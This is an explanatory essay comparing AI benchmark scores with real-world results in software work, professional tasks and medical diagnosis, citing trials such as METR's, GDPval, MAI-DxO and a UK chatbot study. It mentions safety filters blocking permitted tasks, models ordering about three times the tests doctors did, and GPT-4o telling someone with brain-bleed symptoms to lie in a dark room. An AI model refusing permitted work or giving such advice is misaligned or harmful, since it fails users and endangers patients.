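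The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves, so neither the benchmark nor the developers' own impressions predicted the result.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

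Differences in who joined and which tasks they submitted probably made these savings look too small. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, for an average saving of 25%. If developers hold back 30 of the tasks where AI helps, the average saving on the remaining 70 falls to about 14%.

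Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the data were only weak evidence of how much more. It has since been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

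The 19% slowdown is a sound result about developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well, but it is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026. Researchers would struggle to recruit developers for a new trial of the same design.

### What AI companies see in their own research

AI companies can also observe how their agents do on tasks their staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates from OpenAI's November report. In October 2026, agents at the company completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

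Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models for users.

OpenAI itself notes that some of the rise since March could come from better delegation, since researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and may hand over more of those.

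Agents can be very valuable even if they often need help. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, but people seem unlikely to answer this way about a tool that only did well on benchmarks.

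Google reached a more cautious conclusion about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speedup in the AI research process as a whole, but found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

### Is the gap really 33-fold?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares these internal results with METR's time horizons. He estimates that at 80% success, METR's benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

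Those ratios compare benchmark estimates with internal data for the same models. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those multiples imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Twelve minutes sounds incompatible with agents that complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, but the two results fit together. A rough version of METR's S-shaped curve follows from OpenAI's two October results, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands on a logarithmic scale. With $h$ in hours,

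$$\ln\frac{P(h)}{1-P(h)} \approx 0.53 - 0.46 \log_2 h$$

The horizon is about 2.2 hours at a success rate $P(h)$ of 0.5 and about 16 minutes at 0.8, which is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. The same calculation for March shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
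|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Naam emphasizes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted, but his claim also concerns the 80% horizon. The 80% estimates are less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the table.

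*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete on METR's benchmark has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It attributes both figures to the news site The Information.

The comparison between internal and benchmark horizons has several problems. OpenAI described its methods in the report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and updated them for the November figures.

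| Condition | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | a fixed, self-contained set | whatever researchers chose to delegate |
| Human time | mostly measured, with estimates for the longest tasks | estimated |
| Success | mostly automatic scoring | an AI classifier's judgment, with uncertain cases left out |
| Human help | none | possible, but the November rates count only unaided successes |
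| Budget | set by the tester | set by the researcher's use of agents |

The strongest reply to Naam is that METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI may be estimating times for researchers who already know the company's code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that skilled newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on a few issues from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates do assume insiders, converting its horizons to METR's measure would reduce the 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. This correction is tentative, partly because the range comes from very few issues.

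Counting only unaided successes also lowers OpenAI's figures. In the six months covered by the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% unaided rate would mean that agents succeeded on at least 70% of those tasks, with or without help. Benchmark tasks need fewer interventions because their creators have removed most of the ambiguity.

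Critics also pointed out to Naam that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem it has no permission to fix, or to find an effect that isn't there. If one task in five is like this, no model can complete more than 80% of tasks, however short they are. Removing those tasks from the October figures would raise the rough 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, a large increase but far less than 33-fold.

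Naam's benchmark horizons come partly from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR's hours. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores may reliably show which model is better without showing how many times better it is. A ratio such as 33 depends on the conversion being right at the top of the scale, where there is the least data.

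A gap remains despite these objections. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can reliably finish alone. But the evidence is too weak to put the shortfall at 33-fold, and most of that number could come from the two sides measuring time and success differently.

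The token budget can also change a model's time horizon, as AISI found in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's published spending figures are daily totals per researcher (the median was $2,400 in October), so they can't be matched to a token budget for one task.

### Two tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 use a similar standard, whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, but have very different results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or building a financial spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, has 240 complete projects, most of them bought from freelancers. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable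 client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | detailed instructions, with any reference files | the client's brief and the project's input files |
| What it must produce | usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation | a finished project, often video, 3D models, designs or a game |
| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
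| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Result in early 2026 | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The GDPval percentages include ties with the professional. The 2026 scores come from different models and are out of date, since the agents of December 2026 probably do better on both tests. The launch results are easier to compare because they come from the same autumn.

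GDPval's instructions describe the output in detail and usually contain the background that an employee would have to collect. When OpenAI cut the instructions to less than half their length, so that GPT-5 had to work out more of the context itself, the model's results got worse.

The freelance projects also come with a brief, but the model has to plan the whole job, make many pieces and keep them consistent. Suppose a project has ten parts and the model does each one acceptably 80% of the time. If the parts are independent, all ten will be acceptable in about 11% of projects. A model could therefore do well on tasks like GDPval's and still fail most projects made up of such tasks.

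But the difference in score reflects more than the effect of context. Many freelance projects need video editing or 3D software, which AI agents used badly in 2025, and some of their failures were as basic as corrupted files. The gap would probably have been smaller if the freelance projects had called for spreadsheets instead.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval's tasks are inadequate for current models because agents barely existed when OpenAI designed them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, made a newer test for this reason. In November 2026 the best model scored only 12% on the new test, and nearly every model scored zero on its finance and legal tasks.

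But a low score can also come from how testers choose the tasks. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialist companies to make problems that the best models usually fail. They also left out whole sectors, such as insurance and government, where they expected AI to have less impact. Safety filters that block dangerous requests lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The 12% is therefore useful for ranking new models but isn't an estimate of the share of finance or legal work that AI can do. GDPval's 83% isn't one either, because its tasks come with their goals and materials already settled, which pushes the score up.

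In June 2026, Scale AI published another benchmark on which agents rarely met professional standards (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*).

### A laboratory trial with novices

In office work, the model's output is often the product itself, whereas in a laboratory a person has to carry out the model's advice. Hong and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory biology tasks with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. The share who completed the core set of tasks did not differ significantly between the AI group (5.2%) and the internet group (6.6%).

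### What real work contains that the tests leave out

Choosing the goal can be the hardest part of real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to test this. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

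Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The trend is much harder to estimate here than in programming because there are so few tasks and the human scorers may disagree.

OpenAI's staff still make most decisions about goals themselves. In its September report, OpenAI sorted the text its agents wrote by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a tiny share. That share may reflect what researchers choose to delegate as much as what agents can do. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment but also credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to generate important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI.

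A capable model can also fail because it lacks context. A new employee starts without most of a company's background too, but picks it up from colleagues, old messages and mistakes. Most benchmark runs start without that background and end before the model could learn much of it this way. Such knowledge can save people a lot of time. In METR's comparison of newcomers and maintainers, the newcomers were skilled programmers but still took at least five times as long.

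This doesn't have to remain a weakness of AI. Agents with access to a company's files can sometimes find the context faster than a person could. OpenAI researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. The company found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel with human helpers. Troubleshooting suits agents because the researcher can see whether the fix worked.

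The tests mostly leave out working with other people. The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work than most benchmarks, but it excludes projects that need a team or discussion with the client. A freelancer who misunderstands a brief can usually send a draft and correct it, but an agent that misunderstands one in the test fails. Leaving people out can therefore make AI look better or worse than it would be in use. The maintainers' review had the same limitation, because the models never saw a reviewer's comments.

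The maintainers also judged code by standards that the benchmark's tests didn't check, such as whether it was easy to read and fitted the rest of the project. Some of these standards are unwritten and vary from person to person, which is probably part of why the maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes that their projects had once accepted. Even a model that has learned the usual conventions may not know what a particular maintainer wants.

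AI developers can more easily train models on work that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. For a job such as finding out why a program crashes, where the result is easy to check and a failed attempt does little harm, a high benchmark score is fairly good evidence that an agent can do the work. For deciding which product to build next, an employer would learn more by giving the agent a few real decisions from the past year, with the files that staff had at the time, and having those staff judge its proposals.

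## How good are AI medical decisions when the case is already written up?

IBM's question-answering system Watson is an early example of an AI whose contest win did not carry over to medicine. In February 2011, it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, under conditions that suited a computer. Watson received each clue as text at the moment the human players could first see it, and the producers left out clues that relied on pictures or sound. Players must buzz in to answer, and the buzzers work only once the host has finished reading the clue. Watson got an electronic signal at that instant and pressed within milliseconds, while Jennings and Rutter had to react to a light or guess the timing. Champions know the answers to most clues, so buzzer speed often decides who gets to answer.

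IBM then took the Watson name and general approach into cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, according to a 2016 audit by the University of Texas System, and the system was not in clinical use when the auditors wrote. The audit covered contracts and payments and made no judgment about the science, so it doesn't show that the advice was bad. The auditors also found that the adviser did not work with the hospital's new records software.

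The evidence about the advice itself comes from another product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, based on internal IBM documents, that IBM had trained the system on a small number of invented cases and that the system had given "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In one example, apparently also an invented patient, it suggested treating someone who was bleeding severely with a drug that can cause severe bleeding. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

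A quiz clue has one right answer and contains what a player needs to find it, whereas the facts about a cancer patient are spread over years of notes, some facts are missing, and specialists may disagree about the treatment. Today's language models are far more capable than Watson was, but most medical tests still give them a case someone else has prepared.

### What each kind of medical test supplies

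| Kind of test | What the model receives | What a clinician would have to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | a short case and a list of possible answers | collect the facts, pick out the relevant ones and think of the possible diagnoses |
| Vignette | a written case with history, examination and test results | collect the facts and pick out the relevant ones |
| Stepwise case | the findings in stages, whatever it answered before | decide at each stage what to examine or test next |
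| Findings on request | a short opening summary, then results of the tests it orders | get a usable history and carry out the tests |
| Complete real record | the notes and results that staff collected | question and examine the patient, and choose the tests |

Models passed medical licensing exams years ago, and *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the multiple-choice benchmarks as saturated. Vignettes are harder because the model has to come up with the diagnosis itself. But whoever writes a vignette usually knows the diagnosis and leaves out most of the irrelevant details. If a 200-word case mentions a recent trip abroad, the trip is probably a clue, while a hospital record may mention a dozen such things, most of them irrelevant.

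Even real records can contain this kind of hindsight. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test from hospital records for *Diagnosing Before the Answer*. They found that the patient's history in a discharge summary often states the diagnosis, because the doctor writes the history at the end of the stay. They had a language model rewrite each history as it would have been written on arrival, then checked the new versions for anything that gave away the diagnosis.

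More reasoning can't supply a finding that nobody has collected, which may be part of why HealthBench scores hardly rose with a larger budget.

AI models can reach the right final diagnosis even when they handle earlier steps of a case badly. Researchers at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham gave models standardized cases in stages and published the results in April 2026, according to HealthDay (2026). One stage asks for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Mass General Brigham reports that the models were good at the final diagnosis but that every one failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The models could continue after a failure because the next stage gave them new findings regardless. A doctor who starts with a bad list might never order the medical test that produces those findings.

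The 80% figure probably understates what the models could do, though. The researchers disabled web search and reasoning, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

### Written cases and 76 emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series on written cases and real records. Five of the six experiments tested o1-preview on written cases. The models date from 2024, so newer ones would very likely do better.

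| Experiment | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 143 | right diagnosis on its list in 78.3% | lower on 70 shared cases | lower on 101 shared cases |
| Writing up clinical reasoning | 20 | perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| Deciding on next steps in care | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
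| Diagnosing cases never made public | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| Estimating the probability of a disease | 5 | similar to GPT-4 | similar to o1-preview | much more varied |

The difficult cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which has published them for decades as puzzles for readers. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the result, since o1-preview did about as well on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%) as on earlier ones (79.8%).

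Brodeur and colleagues write that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, but some of the differences are uncertain. On the six unpublished cases, the model's estimated lead was 20 points, with an interval from slightly below zero to 41. On the reasoning cases, o1-preview did not list significantly more of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss than physicians did. Most of the physicians' results came from earlier studies.

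In the sixth and most informative experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1 and two senior physicians the text of the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as each record stood at three points. Each could name up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close. They could almost never tell whether a person or a model had written a list.

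| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, when there was the least information. It got 51 of the 76 patients right at that point, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By the time patients were admitted, its lead over the better physician was only two patients, which could easily be chance.

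These records were messier than vignettes, since nobody had tidied them for the study. But the hospital's staff had already questioned and examined the patients and chosen the tests, so the model benefited from their decisions. The two physicians also worked from text alone, so they couldn't see how ill a patient looked or ask another question. Both specialized in internal medicine, so the model wasn't compared with the doctors who normally do this job.

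Diagnosis is also only part of emergency work. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about how urgently to treat someone and whether to admit them, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

### When the diagnostician has to order the tests

In Microsoft's 2025 study, Nori and colleagues made the model collect its own evidence. They turned 304 of the same journal's cases into interactive ones. The model or physician first reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. Each round of questions counts as a $300 doctor's visit, and test prices come from a large US health system.

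In early trials, when the gatekeeper replied that a result was not available, it revealed that the original doctors had not ordered that test, which hinted that the suspected diagnosis was wrong. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the case instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found that none revealed the diagnosis.

The researchers also built an orchestrator called MAI-DxO, a kind of harness in which one model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the orders for errors.

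| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator and a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, no limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels of doctors combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are for medical care. Running the model cost about 15 cents per case, so the computing hardly matters here.

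In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 on its own suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With the orchestrator, it considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital and asked about it. It then confirmed the answer with a targeted test, spending $795 in total.

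The comparison with physicians is much weaker than the comparison between ways of using o3. All 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues sensibly banned these because the published answers are online, but the model could in effect still draw on textbooks from its training. The physicians had no time limit but were asked to do as many cases as possible, and they spent 11.8 minutes on each. The journal also picks its cases for difficulty and teaching value. We can therefore infer little from the physicians' 19.9% score about how often they correctly diagnose their own patients.

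### What changed when physicians could look things up

In an October 2026 paper in *Science*, the Microsoft team included physicians who could use references. *"Better than doctors": MS unveils medical diagnostic tool MAI-DxO* (Park, 2026; in Korean) gives the main results.

| Cases and conditions | Microsoft's system | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
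| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| US emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

References raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 points, which closed almost a quarter of the gap. News reports of the study therefore differ a lot. Park's article leads with a system that is up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, while Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports "more than twice as accurate". Both figures are correct for some physicians in the study.

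The system's lead was also smaller on the emergency cases, mostly because the physicians did better on them. This fits the suspicion that rare teaching cases exaggerate the difference. But 33 points is still a large lead, and I doubt tools alone could explain it. Comparing the system with specialists would better test whether it could replace a referral.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Costs are also hard to compare between such studies. *GraphDx* (2026), which proposes another step-by-step diagnostic system, used a language model to estimate the price of each test, while Microsoft's 2025 study took nearly all of its prices from a health system's published list.

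### Real chest-pain records, one test at a time

Wu and colleagues combined real records with tests that the model has to order. Their November 2026 benchmark, EDBench-CP, uses 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. Chest pain is a good choice because the cause may be a strained muscle or a heart attack. The model starts with what staff knew when the patient arrived, then orders examinations and tests. Each one returns the patient's actual result and is charged at a price based on US Medicare rates. The model has to give a diagnosis within 20 steps.

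The researchers tested ten models on 400 of the visits. The most accurate, Qwen3.8-27B, was right on about half of them. All ten models have published weights and ran on the researchers' own machines, and most are fairly small, so the results don't show what the strongest commercial models of late 2026 can do.

Wu and colleagues also ran each model in two easier set-ups. In one it saw only the arrival information and answered at once, and in the other it saw the whole record. These give a lower and an upper reference point for the model's normal score, so the share of the available benefit that it obtained is

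$$\frac{s_{\text{ordered}} - s_{\text{arrival}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{arrival}}}$$

If a model scores 2.4 out of 5 from the arrival information, 3.6 with the full record and 3.0 when it orders its own tests, then ordering its own tests gave it half the improvement that the full record did. For most of the ten models, this share was between two fifths and four fifths. A test that supplies the whole record would therefore overstate how well they diagnose when they have to choose the evidence.

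Poor choices about which information to look at explain only some of the failures, because in 45% of the failed cases the same model also failed with the full record. The models often based a decision on a single result. A heart attack can show up as a rise in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, so doctors measure it repeatedly. When the models missed a heart attack, they had looked at about one troponin result, although three were available.

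An average score also doesn't show which patients a model gets wrong. Of the 400 patients, 139 had a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta. Each model missed 34 to 63 of these patients (24.5% to 45.3%). Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score and the lowest costs, at a median of $105 per patient, but it missed 42. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B spent $374 and missed 34. That difference could be due to chance, but a low-cost set of tests may include too few tests.

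Four emergency physicians in China also worked on the cases. They scored 2.70 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the best model on the same set, and missed 33.6% of the dangerous conditions. I wouldn't conclude much from this, because the physicians read machine-translated records from a foreign health system, each saw different patients, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%.

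The benchmark can also be unfair to a good diagnostician. If the diagnostician orders a test that the original doctors never ordered, the software reports that no result exists but still charges for the test. This avoids Microsoft's invented results but brings back the hint that Nori and colleagues had removed.

### General models against specialized medical ones

Three of the ten models in that study had extra medical training, but they scored no higher than the best general models of similar size and reached the 20-step limit far more often. When one of them, Hulu-Med, reached the limit, two thirds of its steps were repeat orders for a test that had no result. Wu and colleagues suggest that medical training adds knowledge without teaching a model when to stop.

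*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial products that answer clinicians' questions. The general models did better on 1,000 test items from a medical exam benchmark and HealthBench, and GPT-5 scored highest.

However, exam questions and written conversations are a poor match for how doctors use such products. A doctor checking a drug dose may care most about getting a short answer with a reliable reference, which exam scores don't measure. A buyer can't assume a tool is more accurate because it is labeled "medical", but a general model's higher exam score doesn't show which is more useful in a clinic.

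### Why an accuracy score hides over-testing

Accuracy measures only whether the diagnosis is right. In Microsoft's study, o3 scored 78.6% alone and 79.9% with the orchestrator and a spending limit, but alone it spent $5,454 more per patient. A researcher on the Mass General Brigham study raised the same problem in an interview with Medical Economics, asking whether a model that reached the right diagnosis had ordered too many tests or delayed a stroke patient's care by an hour.

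A study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026 measured how much care AI systems would order at ordinary visits. The researchers gave them 200 real notes from outpatient and emergency visits, without the doctor's plan, and asked for a plan. They then priced the tests and referrals at Medicare rates. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that plans from 20 general models averaged $314 per visit, 3.2 times the physicians' average of $97. The cheapest model averaged $209 and the most expensive $599. The study also tested four other systems, and the ones built for medicine did not order less, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

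Tests cost $176 per visit in the AI plans and $71 in the physicians', which accounts for about half of the cost difference. Extra referrals explain most of the rest. The physicians had ordered no tests at 133 of the 200 visits. Depending on the model, the AI plans added tests at 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard set of blood tests. Telling the models to be careful with money reduced costs, but not to the physicians' level.

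This seems to conflict with Microsoft's result, where the orchestrator cost less than the physicians. But the orchestrator includes a role for challenging wasteful tests, and the patients in that study all had serious, hard-to-identify illnesses. At an ordinary visit, the best decision is often to do nothing yet. A doctor who can see that a patient looks well, or arrange to see them again next week, has better grounds for that decision than a model reading a note.

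The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out, so some of the extra spending might have helped patients. The study compared plans on paper, so it doesn't show how many of the extra tests would have found anything.

Unnecessary tests can also do harm, because healthy people sometimes get abnormal results. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test so that about 95% of healthy people fall inside it. If a panel makes $n$ independent measurements, the chance that a healthy person has at least one abnormal result is

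$$1 - 0.95^n$$

A comprehensive metabolic panel, one of the tests the models most often added, makes 14 measurements. If each measurement independently had a 5% chance of being abnormal in a healthy patient, 51% of healthy patients would get at least one abnormal result. The true figure is lower because the measurements are related, but many healthy patients would still get a result that worries them and leads to more tests.

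Diagnostic benchmarks rarely penalize a model for diagnosing an illness that isn't there. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would do this, because none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. EDBench-CP includes milder causes of chest pain, but only in patients whom the hospital admitted. To measure false alarms, testers would have to include the people whom doctors examined and sent home, and follow them long enough to check that the doctors were right.

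## What happens when patients and clinicians use these systems?

A person who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to decide which details to mention and what to do about the reply. Tests that give a model a complete case description skip both steps. When researchers include these steps, most of the model's advantage can disappear.

### Patients asking a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Andrew Bean also led the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks.

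Each participant read a medical scenario and imagined being the patient. Participants then chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

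The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Right action, model alone |
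|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases. After these conversations, participants listed a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

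The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if the chatbot users were right 34.5% of the time, their odds were 0.53. The control group's odds would then be 0.93, a success rate of about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why the models did worse in conversation. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never added any. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

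The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two people given a scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would ask about. The first reply was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it started.

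Many participants also failed to use correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The fall from 94.9% to below 34.5% probably overstates the loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, so a model that wrote a long list had more chances to be right than a participant who named one condition. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, and accuracy fell much less, from 56.3% for the models alone to about 43%. For Llama 3, that drop was not statistically significant.

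### What exam questions and simulated patients missed

Bean and colleagues then checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people using the models did.

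Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less, even though talking to the model makes them seem realistic. In 300 conversations, GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge and asked one of the three models for help. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

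A simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. If people's scores rose one point for every point that simulated scores rose, a line fitted through them would have a slope of 1. For choosing an action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give developers little reason to replace human testers with simulated ones.

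### Would newer models and real patients do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far stronger. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people would get better results from them.

A better model should reduce the first loss, especially if it asks about missing symptoms, but that alone might not be enough. In the study, participants' success rate was about half the rate at which the models mentioned a relevant condition. If a newer model mentioned one every time and people still used only half of those suggestions, they would be right about 50% of the time, roughly the same as the control group. For people to do much better, the model would also have to make clear which suggestion matters most. I expect that current models do this better than GPT-4o did in 2024, but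 measuring how much better would take another randomized study.

The effect of the role-playing is harder to judge. Participants received £2.25 and were not in pain, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. Real patients can also answer a question about their symptoms without searching a text. But the text had already picked out and described the symptoms, which real patients must do for themselves, sometimes while frightened. The control group also role-played, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

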